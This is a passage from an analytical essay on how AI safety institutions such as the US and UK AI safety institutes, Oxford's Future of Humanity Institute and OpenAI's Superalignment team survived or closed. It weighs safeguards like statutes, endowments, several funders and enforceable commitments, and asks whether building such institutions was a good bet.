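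Even after a law authorizes spending, Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, less than the $28 million the administration proposed for 2027. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because the right figure was still unclear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $300 million over three years.

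Statutes are also slow to change, so a list of duties can become outdated. The June draft named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The House Science Committee says it then added trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. A catch-all clause would let the director study other dangers, but a director under political pressure would find it easier to defend work that the law requires.

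The bill has support from both parties. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. Two senators from each party introduced a related bill in February, according to the U.S. Senate (2026). That bill would authorize the center to promote voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to create places to test AI, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

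Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) described the deadlock in September, and two months later members of both parties formed a caucus to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

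British proposals have mostly concerned the institute's power over companies, but one would also have protected it from ministers. According to Tech Monitor, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill in 2024 that would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, independent of its department. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister restated the government's preference for existing regulators (Parallel Parliament). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

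Parliament has since increased the pressure. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the gaps in existing protections in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth". In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop dangerous development or use.

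A right of access would help the institute if a company refused to cooperate, but would not stop a minister from closing it. Arm's-length status would protect it better from a hostile minister, though British arm's-length bodies have often merged, changed their names or closed. A law could provide both, but neither would have guaranteed access to American models in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to hold them back.

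### Legal independence and a right to leave

A new institution may need a university's name and payroll, or a company's models, before it can stand alone as a nonprofit. It can still agree with its host at the start on how it may leave, while both sides are on good terms. The agreement should settle:

- what would trigger the right to leave, such as a hiring freeze of more than six months
- who owns the name, website, data and software
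- whether funders will transfer the unspent part of a grant
- how long the host must go on employing the staff during the move.

The length of notice matters. Effective Ventures gave its projects one to two years to become independent organizations, whereas the last staff at Oxford had only months between the decision not to renew their contracts and the closure.

Such an agreement might have saved the Future of Humanity Institute. Much of its largest grant was unspent, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had already shown that a team could leave and do well. But senior staff did not want to give up the Oxford name, so they might have put off leaving until too few people remained. A clause that forced a decision after a six-month freeze would have been safer than an option with no deadline.

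A right to leave would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team much less. The team needed unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, which OpenAI was unlikely to promise to a departing group. An independent team could have taken its people and published methods with it, but some of those people and methods reached Anthropic anyway.

An independent organization has to pay for a board, accountants, lawyers and insurance, which is a heavy burden for a group of five researchers. The host may also refuse to sign the agreement, but the founders would then at least know, before hiring anyone, how much control it wanted to keep.

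### Reserves, endowments and several funders

A reserve gives an institution time to find another funder, cut spending in an orderly way or move. The Alignment Research Center could return its FTX grant because it had spent little of it, while Lightcone could not. A reserve helps only if the institution can spend it without its host's permission, which Oxford's institute could not do.

An endowment provides income indefinitely but requires a very large gift. If it pays out 4% a year, it has to be 25 times the annual budget. Lightcone's reduced budget of $3 million would need an endowment of $75 million. The £13.3 million award to the Future of Humanity Institute, if invested, would have produced about £530,000 a year, enough to employ a handful of researchers but far too little for 40 staff.

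Sandberg recommended this kind of long-term money, and a small group would have put less strain on the faculty office. But donors would have tied up millions of pounds that could have paid for urgent work elsewhere, which is a serious drawback if the most dangerous period of AI development is only a few years away.

An institution with several funders is more likely to lose part of its income than an institution with one, but much less likely to lose all of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. An institution with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year. With three equal funders, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least a third rises to 27%. A modest reserve works well alongside several funders because it can cover the smaller, more common losses.

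This calculation is too optimistic for AI safety, because a crash in AI shares could make several donors cut back at the same time. Having more funders also means more applications, reports and rules about whose money to accept, such as METR's refusal to take donations from AI companies.

None of this would have kept Superalignment open, since OpenAI had enough money and chose to spend it on other things. An endowment from FTX would not have been safe either, because the bankruptcy estate could have tried to claw it back.

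### Promises that outsiders can enforce

OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power without specifying a schedule, a way to measure compliance or a penalty. A stronger pledge would be a contract with someone who has a reason to enforce it, such as a foundation. It would specify an amount of chip time for each quarter and let an outside auditor check that the company provided it. If the company fell short, it could owe the foundation enough money to buy the missing computing time for independent researchers.

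Such a contract could have secured resources for Superalignment, but OpenAI could still have dissolved the team and given the computing time to others. To protect the team, the contract would also have had to cover its staffing and its right to publish. Companies would probably promise less if outsiders could enforce the promise, but a binding commitment of 5% of computing time may be worth more than a vague commitment of 20%.

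The White House has recently relied on vaguer promises. ABC News reports that President Trump asked AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte, would turn some commitments into legal duties. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says it would require independent audits and incident reports from large developers, with requirements that vary by size. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state rules, so it might displace California's law on developers' safety frameworks. Outsiders could gain or lose, depending on who could enforce the national standard.

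Someone also has to notice a broken promise. The people who knew most about Superalignment's shortage of computing power had a financial reason to stay silent. The Commons business committee lists whistleblower protection among the gaps in British policy. An audit clause is much more useful when employees can safely talk to the auditor.

### More than one patron

An institution with several patrons can lose one and still have someone to defend it. Both main parties backed the British institute before the 2024 election, and Labour kept it after winning. The American institute's taskforce with the security agencies gave it allies outside the Commerce Department. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its best access to the company's leaders when its patron, Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

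A company could give its safety team a second patron by having it report to a board committee as well as to an executive. Receiving reports would add little by itself, so the committee would also need to meet the team without managers present and approve any decision to close the team or cut its resources.

Broad support also has limits when one patron holds most of the power. Republican and Democratic members of Congress objected to the American center's silence in 2026, but in November it still did not appear to have resumed publishing assessments of models. Congressional committees can write letters, but they have less power over the center than the White House, which can give it instructions. Congress could cut the center's budget, but that would hurt the staff whose work it wanted to protect.

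Each additional patron brings its own demands. Security agencies want tests of cyberattacks, business departments want help for industry, and civil rights groups want work on bias. An institute that accepts every request may keep its funding but neglect the problem it was founded to work on.

### Tools, methods and agreements that can move

Some safeguards protect the work even if the institution closes. Researchers can release software under an open licence, document it well enough for strangers to use, and find a second organization willing to maintain it. Inspect, the British testing framework, already has users outside the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it could become the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits, AI companies and firms that sell testing services. They also want the national accreditation service to certify firms that meet agreed requirements. Other organizations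 would then have their own reasons to keep the methods in use.

Published methods helped Superalignment's research more than any contract did, because academics could repeat the weak-to-strong experiment without OpenAI's permission. The Future of Humanity Institute also left influential papers, but its programme on digital minds depended on people who had not finished the work. Regularly publishing research plans, failed attempts and data would have made such a programme easier to resume.

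To outlast a reorganization or closure, a testing agreement can name "the institute and any successor", specify whether the other party must consent to a transfer, and keep old test results available for comparison. It can also name a substitute to take over if the institute closes. The American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the change of government, but the center renegotiated them to suit its new mandate, so the original terms may not have survived.

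Openness also has drawbacks. Once test questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less informative. Detailed attack methods may help criminals. An institution can publish its software and general method but leave private questions with a trusted partner. The June draft of the American bill would allow the center to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. However, the center could not publish a developer's information without that developer's consent, so some of the most valuable knowledge would remain hard to pass on.

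### Bodies outside any one administration

Several proposals from 2026 would move part of the work outside the control of a single department. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent standards body. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in November that would require outside testing of frontier models, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training.

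The proposals address different weaknesses. A standards body could keep its staff and methods through an election, but companies could ignore it if it had no legal backing. Mandatory testing would stop a company from ending all outside evaluation, but would not by itself protect a particular tester, such as METR, whose access Anthropic could now end. If companies could choose and pay their own testers, they could favour lenient ones, so a standards body or regulator should assign the testers or at least approve them.

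A levy set by law would be a safer source of money for an independent body than voluntary fees or an annual grant. Voluntary fees would let the largest companies threaten to leave, and an annual grant would return control to politicians. If board members also served overlapping terms, no single company or new president could replace the whole leadership at once. Large developers might still dominate the technical committees, since they employ most of the people who know how frontier models work. They can also afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't.

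Under a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Defense Department would choose existing federally funded research centres, which outside organizations run under contract, to assess the standards the government uses to evaluate frontier AI. The proposal responds to the concern that nobody outside the government's classified process has the expertise to catch its errors. These centres already have security clearances and technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new agency. But they depend on government contracts, and would be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting a determined administration.

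### When an institution should end

All these safeguards could also protect an institution that no longer deserves protection. Sandberg regretted the closure at Oxford but found some consolation that his institute "did not live past its time". He warned that organizations can lose their mission and keep using money and people that newer projects need.

Protected bodies can also drift from their original purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not want the British institute to become a research funder or to lead the use of AI in public services, because its technical staff are scarce. Ministers may find such work more attractive than tests that embarrass companies. An institute with guaranteed money could do this work for years before anyone questioned the change.

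Capture is harder to detect, because an institute that depends on developers may look productive. The June draft would require the American center's director to consult AI developers before publishing standards, and would bar governments from using information developers supply to regulate them. Both rules encourage companies to cooperate, but they also give companies considerable influence over a body that is supposed to test their products, and making the center permanent would lock in that arrangement.

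Some teams should have an end date. A four-year effort to solve a defined research problem, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to be, can finish, hand over its results and close. A group that opens a neglected subject can also stop once others have taken it up, much as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to do with whole fields. But testing has to be repeated with each new model, so society needs a permanent way to do it, though not necessarily through the same organization.

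An end date should come with a decision about what happens next. A year earlier, outside reviewers could assess whether the problem remains, whether the institution still works on it and whether someone else could do it better. If the institution closes, money set aside at the start could pay staff to finish their work and transfer their data. The June draft would expire five years after enactment but did not require a review of whether the center should continue, so the center's survival would depend on whether Congress had time to act that year.

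### Does a safer name protect the work?

Supporters of the British and American changes could argue that dropping "safety" allowed the institutes to survive under governments that disliked the word. Afterward, the British institute grew and continued its alignment research, and the American center signed agreements with more companies.

The dates make the American case less convincing. The institute escaped the worst of the cuts in March 2025, three months before it was renamed. Under the new name, it lost two directors and was ordered to stop publishing. After Lutnick announced the change in 2025, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, who attributed the survival of the core mission to bipartisan support and said lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority. Carson's view has held up better than the theory about the name, since the center was short of both resources and authority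 in 2026. The House bill would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, without fully solving either problem.

The effect of renaming cannot be measured because no comparable institute kept "safety" in its name under the same government. In both countries the new name came with a narrower mandate, which may have mattered more to politicians than the wording. Renaming is worth trying if the alternative is closure and the institution keeps its written duties, since giving them up would sacrifice some of the work it was trying to protect.

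### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Loss of host | Loss of funder | Loss of patron | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Strong against abolition by a minister | Weak, since legislators must still provide money | Partial: duties remain, but leaders can go | Slow to pass and to update |
| Right to spin out | Strong if staff use it early | None | Partial, if new backers exist | Overheads; loss of the host's name or models |
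| Reserve or endowment | Partial, if the host does not control it | Strong, for as long as the money lasts | Partial: buys time | Less money for current work |
| Several funders | Weak | Strong, unless they all lose money together | Partial | More fundraising and more conditions |
| Enforceable promises | Partial: can require notice or compensation | Partial: can secure payments already promised | Partial: a new leader inherits them | Hosts and companies promise less |
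| Several patrons | Partial | Partial | Strong, unless one can overrule the rest | A broader, less focused mission |
| Portable tools and agreements | Work can continue elsewhere | Work can continue elsewhere | Work can continue elsewhere | Public tests lose value and may help attackers |
| Independent standards body | Strong | Depends on who pays | Strong against one administration | Influence of large companies |
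| New name | Weak | Weak | Possibly useful for a time | Risk of a narrower mission |

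## Whether building institutions was a good bet

Safeguards take money and attention, so founders need to know how much they would lose if an institution closed or changed its purpose. They also need to know whether the same work would have happened without it.

### What persisted in each case

The table covers the five cases with the most public evidence. None of these bodies had the legal power to compel anyone, so "authority" here means an official mandate.

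| Institution | People | Ideas | Tools | Agreements | Budget | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Partly kept | Kept | Partly kept | None known | Lost | Lost |
| Superalignment team | Partly kept | Kept | Kept | None known | Lost | Lost |
| FTX Future Fund | Partly kept | Partly kept | None known | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| UK institute | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept | Partly kept |
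| US institute | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept | Partly kept |

The column on people was the hardest to mark. At least half of the people who wrote Superalignment's best-known paper stayed in alignment research. Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's senior researchers stayed in the field, but there is no full record of the junior ones. The British institute is marked "kept" because it grew and several early leaders moved to related government jobs, but this is the least certain mark in the column because there is no staff list. The American institute's technical staff kept their jobs through the 2025 cuts, but an unknown number left later.

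Superalignment's budget counts as lost because its main resource was computing power, and no public evidence shows that the promised amount went to aligning superintelligence. The British institute's decision to drop bias could count against either its ideas or its authority, but it appears under authority because bias was never a large part of the testing. The American agreements count as only partly kept because the center renegotiated them.

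The FTX fund's most distinctive idea was to let outsiders choose grants, a practice called regranting. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, includes newer regranting programmes, but it is unclear whether they took the method from FTX.

The three bodies that ended lost their money and mandates but left ideas and people behind. The two government institutes kept their money, their tools and part of their mandates.

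### What can travel without an organization

Research directions seldom disappear, partly because researchers keep their skills when they change jobs and anyone can read published papers or run free software. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists no separate event for reward modelling after 2017, but papers on reward models and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then the technique was a standard part of training chatbots.

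The same dataset records 24 new organizations in 2024, the most in any year, although the Future of Humanity Institute and Superalignment both ended that year. Part of the increase comes from more thorough collection of recent events. The dataset is also incomplete. It lists only three closures, including Superalignment, and omits the Global Priorities Institute.

Testers who leave a government institute keep their skills but lose their access to unreleased models, because the developer's agreement is with the institute. In September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access. It still had its staff and software, but they could not replace the missing models.

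Former members of an institution also lose its legal standing, so they have to set up or join another body before they can employ people, hold a grant or sign a contract together. The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers could take their ideas out of Oxford, but the unspent part of their largest grant did not automatically transfer with them.

The value of institutions as a place for unfashionable work is harder to assess. Sandberg recalls that many of the institute's topics drew "sneers of derision" years before others took them seriously. Work on foundations and long-term strategy, which the institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute specialized in, fell from 67% of the dataset's events in 2005–2013 (about six events) to 6% in 2024–2026 (about five). The share may have fallen only because the rest of the field grew. Well-known researchers such as Nick Bostrom can start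 another organization to pursue odd questions, but a 25-year-old with no reputation probably can't.

### The bet as a formula

Suppose an institution produces value *v* in each year that it is open, and has the same chance *h* of closing every year. When it closes, it leaves a salvage value *S*, the value that its people, ideas and tools go on producing afterward. The chance that it is still open in its second year is 1 − h, in its third (1 − h)², and so on. Its expected output while open is therefore

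v + v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v/h

and its total expected value is about v/h + S. This ignores discounting, so a benefit in 30 years counts as much as one today. Both *v* and *S* should exclude whatever the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere.

The numbers below are illustrative, and the units arbitrary. The two closure rates are the estimate for the nine bodies counted earlier and the top of that estimate's plausible range.

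| Illustrative institution | v | h | v/h | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 10 | 5% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Short-lived, otherwise the same | 10 | 15% | 67 | 50 | 117 |
| Short-lived, twice as productive | 20 | 15% | 133 | 50 | 183 |
| Short-lived, twice as productive, with more salvage | 20 | 15% | 133 | 120 | 253 |

A short-lived institution is a better bet than a durable one when its extra annual output and salvage value make up for the output it loses by closing sooner. At these closure rates, if both leave the same salvage value, the short-lived one has to produce more than three times as much per year. If their annual output is the same, it has to leave over 133 units more salvage value, which is more than 13 years of output.

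Durability matters less if the important period is short. Suppose only the next five years matter, because AI will by then have become either safe or uncontrollable. With *v* at 10, the durable institution's expected output in that time is about 45 units and the short-lived one's is about 37. The short-lived one would then need to be only 22% more productive to catch up, rather than three times as productive. Salvage would also be worth less, because only what people used before the deadline would count.

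The formula treats salvage value, *S*, as fixed, but some institutions build it up slowly. Superalignment published its most influential paper five months after OpenAI announced the team, so much of its known salvage value existed early. The Future of Humanity Institute was nine years old when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and 12 when it started the programme that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. If Oxford had closed the institute when its original three-year grant ran out in 2008, it would have left a conference, a book of essays and some papers on human enhancement. A founder who expects an institution to be short-lived should therefore choose work that others can use within a year or two.

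Annual output also varies. An institution under a hiring freeze may stay open for years while producing less and less, so v/h overstates its value. Output can even be negative, for example if a testing body gives false assurance about dangerous models, in which case a longer life makes the bet worse.

### The case that institutions were mere containers

All of this assumes that the institutions caused the work. Perhaps able people would have done it anyway, and the institutions only provided office space and an affiliation. In that case, *v* and *S* would both be close to zero after we subtract what would have happened without the institutions, and a closure would do little harm beyond the disruption of moving.

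The Future of Humanity Institute is good evidence for this view. Bostrom had published on existential risk before it opened, and he and Anders Sandberg already belonged to the same online community of transhumanists. Bostrom was writing a book when Oxford closed the institute, and according to Ough, he went back to work after taking in the news. A colleague of Sandberg's credited the institute's success to rare people and their culture, and said this culture had already spread to wider networks.

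After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Jan Leike and some of his colleagues also took up the same problem at Anthropic, and the rest of the field did not wait for OpenAI to revive the team. People rejected by one institution could also enter the field through another. Asya Bergal (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Ryan Kidd applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Humanity Institute, then joined the pilot of MATS, a mentorship program for new alignment researchers that he now directs.

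### The reply: recruitment, training and a hearing

The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on what people did after an institution closed. Researchers may manage without an institution once it has helped them gain colleagues, a reputation and a developed set of questions, but that doesn't show they would have gained these without it.

The institute's early years are more informative. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline. The institute had none of these at the start. Its researchers were already interested in existential risk but had to spend part of their time on projects that brought in money. After Open Philanthropy's large grants, they could expand in directions they chose themselves. So the same people did different work when the terms of their funding changed. Grants to individual researchers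 could perhaps have achieved this, but only if the donor already knew whom to support.

The institute also brought together people who might not otherwise have met. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* and Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, gave a talk. Its members began to publish regularly at mainstream AI conferences, partly because many AI researchers doubted that AI safety was a science. In 2006 they helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. Sandberg and the researcher Peter Eckersley started another organization, the AI Objectives Institute, while putting off work on a joint paper.

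Funders paid for recruitment as well as research. After May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.1 million over two years for the institute's programmes for early-career researchers, as part of its effort to get more people to study humanity's long-run future. Oxford froze the institute's hiring around the same time, so the money may have bought less than Open Philanthropy hoped.

The container argument works best for established thinkers such as Bostrom, who could have written a good deal in an ordinary philosophy post. It is weaker for junior researchers, whom someone had to find and train. It is partly right for Superalignment, whose members could move but could run many of their experiments only at another company with large models. It fails for the government institutes' tests of unreleased models, because private individuals, however talented, could not have signed the testing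 agreements on a government's behalf.

### What researchers say drew them in

Surveys of people in the field offer some evidence about recruitment. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a late 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had most increased the good they expected to do. Most of them worked on, or were interested in, improving the long-run future. The Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom's writing were among the influences that ranked highest across several measures.

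On one measure, organizations received about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, writings 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. These figures cover only the roughly 38% of listed answers that the researchers could assign to one of those categories. The rest included a supportive family and a naturally altruistic outlook, so it remains quite possible that committed people would have entered the field regardless.

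Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. It asked 329 people to name the four main influences on their careers without suggesting any. Bergal gives these counts, among others:

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
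| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Global Priorities Institute | 5 | 2% |

At most about 10% of respondents named the Future of Humanity Institute or the writing of Bostrom or Ord. But the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the institute was shrinking. The institute did better in the 2020 survey, which mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, when it was growing. It may also have influenced people indirectly, through university groups that discussed its ideas.

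Both surveys are biased toward success. People who tried AI safety work and gave it up, or were put off by the movement, were unlikely to be invited. The funder also chose many of the respondents, and some organizations it funded helped find others. In 2023, 60% of respondents named something that the funder supported, but they knew the funder was running the survey.

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his research as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute was "kind of useless impact wise". But he said that his year of internships there and elsewhere convinced him that he could help and had realistic job options. A list of papers would miss this effect on his career. Bergal chose people whose work she thought important, so such accounts show how an institution can matter, but not how often it does.

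A better test would compare applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. If about as many of the rejected applicants were working on AI safety five years later, and doing it equally well, the container argument would be much stronger. There are now enough applicants for this. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%, and they expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The study would still miss people who never applied but changed careers because of a book.

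### Counting the same credit twice

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how easily the credit given to separate influences can add up to more than the whole result. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university. A personal grant later let him start AI safety research without worrying about money, and he then spent several months at MATS. In 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS" and that the personal grants had been "super important".

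Suppose that the book, the grant and MATS were each necessary. Then Apollo would not exist if any one of them had been missing, but a funder who credited each with creating Apollo and added up the credit would count Apollo three times. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* makes the general point that if four organizations are all necessary for a benefit *x*, each has a counterfactual impact of *x*, but their combined impact is still *x*, not 4*x*.

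A funder deciding whether to save MATS, and expecting the other contributors to continue, can reasonably credit MATS with the whole benefit of Apollo. To judge whether the field as a whole has been worth its cost, the funder should count that benefit only once. The credit can then be divided, for example by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Three equally necessary parties would each receive a third.

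This history of closures has the same problem of counting one achievement more than once. *Superintelligence* could count as an achievement of Bostrom, the institute, James Martin's gift or Oxford. Weak-to-strong generalization could count both as OpenAI's output and as salvage value from the team it dissolved. Adding up all these claims would make institution-building look far better than it was.

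### What founders and funders say in hindsight

Bostrom and two of his early colleagues at the Oxford institute disagree about how long it should have lasted. Sandberg thinks it did "unexpectedly well" for a three-year project and could have achieved far more if it had been able to continue. Bostrom wishes he had ended it in 2019 or 2020, apparently because he thinks its annual output had fallen below what its people could have done elsewhere. Ough reports that Ord, in his eulogy at the pub, said that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organization, and that maybe this was okay.

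Funders have become more enthusiastic about recruiting and training people, though not necessarily through large research institutes. Bergal moved to this work full time because she thought her team had several times, perhaps ten times, the impact of the team that funded technical research in 2021. She thinks the gap has since narrowed. She has an interest in the conclusion, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She also acknowledges that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

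Buck Shlegeris, who leads the technical safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, has less reason to favour training programmes. He told Bergal that Redwood and MATS represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that MATS looked at least competitive. He thought anyone who would have advised against joining MATS early had turned out to be wrong. MATS began as a project of full-time students at Stanford, so it also needed much less than a £13.3 million grant to get started.

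Fellowships have not replaced everything a research institute does. A comment on *Survey of AI safety* quotes the view that most fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, and that the field most needs experienced people who can start and lead organizations. Someone can learn to run an experiment in a fellowship of a few months, but is unlikely to learn how to manage a reluctant host institution or a nervous donor.

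The funders' surveys also weakened the case for betting everything on one exceptional institution. Before the 2020 results, Rose and his colleagues thought it plausible that a few efforts had mattered over 100 times as much to respondents as the rest. The differences were large, but much smaller than that. Bergal still believes the overall effect of such work has been very positive, even after subtracting serious harm such as Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. She bases this on her own judgment of the whole record and says she has heard a number of arguments to the contrary.
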